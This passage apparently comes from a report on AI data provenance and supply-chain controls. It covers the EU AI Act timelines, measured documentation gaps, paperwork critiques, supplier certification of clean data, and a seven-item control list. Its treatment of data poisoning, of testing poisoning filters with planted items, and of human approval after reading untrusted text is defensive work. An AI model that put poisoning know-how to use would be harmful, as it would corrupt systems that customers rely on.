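| California's AB 2013 | Public documentation of the data used to train generative AI | Law since January 2026 |

In 2026, the EU moved the dates when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit, and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

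The postponement gives Europe's standards bodies time to write detailed standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't wait for the standards before they start keeping records.

The insurer sells motor policies, so its assistant probably falls outside the high-risk insurance category. Even if the assistant were high-risk, Article 10 wouldn't directly cover a price table or wiki page that it looks up later, because the article concerns the data used to develop a model. Errors in those sources would reach customers sooner, though. Article 15 comes closer to covering these sources because it applies to the working system.

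If the licensed model is on sale in the EU, its developer must publish a summary of the training content, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026. The insurer should attach the summary to its register entry, though the summary probably won't show whether one poisoned page was in the data.

### How practice compares

Several measurements from earlier sections show how far common practice falls short of these documents.

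| Request | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| State a licence | More than 70% of 1,858 text datasets had none on GitHub or Hugging Face (*The Data Provenance Initiative*) |
| List the training data | 7.1% of models on Hugging Face did so in the site's metadata (*Permissive-Washing*) |
| Publish hashes of the raw data | Two of ten image datasets did at first, and eight after researchers contacted the maintainers (Carlini and colleagues) |
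| Record changes | US agencies acknowledged changes in 15 of 114 substantially altered health datasets (Freilich and Kesselheim) |

These figures come from different years. They cover mostly public data, so they are weak evidence about private vendors, and they don't measure how many datasets have signatures. The rise from two to eight is still encouraging because it followed a direct request and no law required it.

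Commercial developers disclose less. Many of the largest treat their training data as a trade secret, according to *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). Buyers therefore often know least about the most widely used models. The memo recommends recording each gap as a "known unknown". Its evidence that companies are adopting AI bills of materials is thin. It mentions commercial tools, open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally.

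### The paperwork objection

Critics say that these rules produce documents without making anyone safer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the 2026 amendment allowed more time without fixing this. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment extended simplified technical documentation, previously reserved for small firms, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also stay within a financial limit. The simplified documentation takes less time to complete but may be no more useful.

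Some of the requested information is also too vague to check. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that much of the G7 list is hard to measure or define (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). For example, a supplier could truthfully write "encryption" under "security controls" and tell the customer almost nothing.

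Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with fewer fields, which for datasets include the name, version, location, hash or similar identifier, licence and supplier. They would add lineage and processing history once the industry agrees how to record them. Waiting makes sense for records that companies exchange, but the insurer needs both in its own records. Without a processing history, it could not have found the program that deleted the footnote from its claims rules.

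Frequent changes make the burden worse. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports the agencies' concern that issuing a new bill of materials for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both supplier and customer with paperwork. The agencies suggest automated snapshots as a partial answer. The insurer's lockfiles work this way, with a program writing 365 of them a year without anyone filling in a form.

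Good records save work after a failure, which is the best reply to the objection. The answer log reduced the search for answers based on the false bulletin from more than 2,800 hours to 38. Friedman and Leiserson describe two requests that a supplier should be able to handle: responding to news of a risk, and saying whether its product contains a particular component. An auditor can test the second by asking which of a supplier's models were trained on LAION-5B. If the supplier can't answer within a day or two, its bill of materials is inadequate.

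The critics are right about documents that nobody uses. If no drill, alarm or decision depends on a form and no law requires it, the insurer should drop it.

### Can a supplier certify clean data?

The NSA's guidance advises data users to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". It also advises curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

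No curator of a large dataset can establish the second claim, because even a large sample misses most planted items. The guidance describes filtering by model developers as a "best-effort endeavor" and says prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. A supplier that signs anyway is either careless or relying on the words "to the best of their ability".

Supporters can reply that a certificate still makes the supplier look for problems and gives the customer a legal claim if the supplier lied. Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and laws against false claims can support such statements if the requirements are clear. They also warn that vague self-certification gives suppliers too little reason to collect the data.

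The narrower claim about known bad data is easier to check. A supplier can compare its files with published lists of bad hashes and report the lists, the date and the number of matches. The NSA also suggests that suppliers describe their filters and provide test results. The insurer could write these terms into its contracts in place of a general promise of clean data:

- the supplier names the lists and filters it used, and when
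- it provides the filters' results on a test that the customer chose
- it reports any bad item it discovers later within an agreed time.

The insurer could test the supplier's filter by hiding 100 altered pictures among 10,000 ordinary ones and asking the supplier to return everything the filter flags. If the filter finds 90, its true detection rate for that kind of picture is probably between 82% and 95%. The test doesn't measure how well the filter catches tricks the insurer didn't think of, but it is more informative than a signed certificate.

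### A minimum set of controls

A team of five can't run everything described so far. It should start with these seven controls:

1. A spreadsheet that lists every external source, its owner, its licence, who can change it and what the system may do with it.
2. A dated copy and a SHA-256 hash of every file the system uses, with the system pinned to one approved version.
3. Automatic checks on format, row count, range and the share of values that changed, with the last good file as the fallback.
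4. Separate accounts for people and programs, and a second person's approval for any data that affects money or customers' rights.
5. A log of the sources and versions behind each answer, including the text of any web page.
6. A rule that a person approves every payment or outgoing message if the system has read text from an untrusted source.
7. A written rollback procedure that at least two people have practised.

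The team can leave out public logs, proofs of training, and unlearning. It should avoid training on pages collected from the open web, since it can't check them properly. Every three months it should run all four drills, tracing ten answers instead of 30. If one answer in ten is untraceable, ten traces have a 65% chance of revealing the problem, and a year's 40 traces have a 98% chance.

A large developer should add controls that protect the people who build on its models and datasets. It should sign its dataset manifests and enter each release in a public log. It should record the order in which it fed training data to each model, so it can find a clean checkpoint. Before each major training run, it should hide test items in a copy of the data and publish how many its filters caught. To recall a version, it needs a current list of the organisations that use it and a way to tell them which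 models are affected.

It should also pay outside auditors to choose the drills and run them without notice, because employees who operate a control may avoid the tests it is likely to fail.
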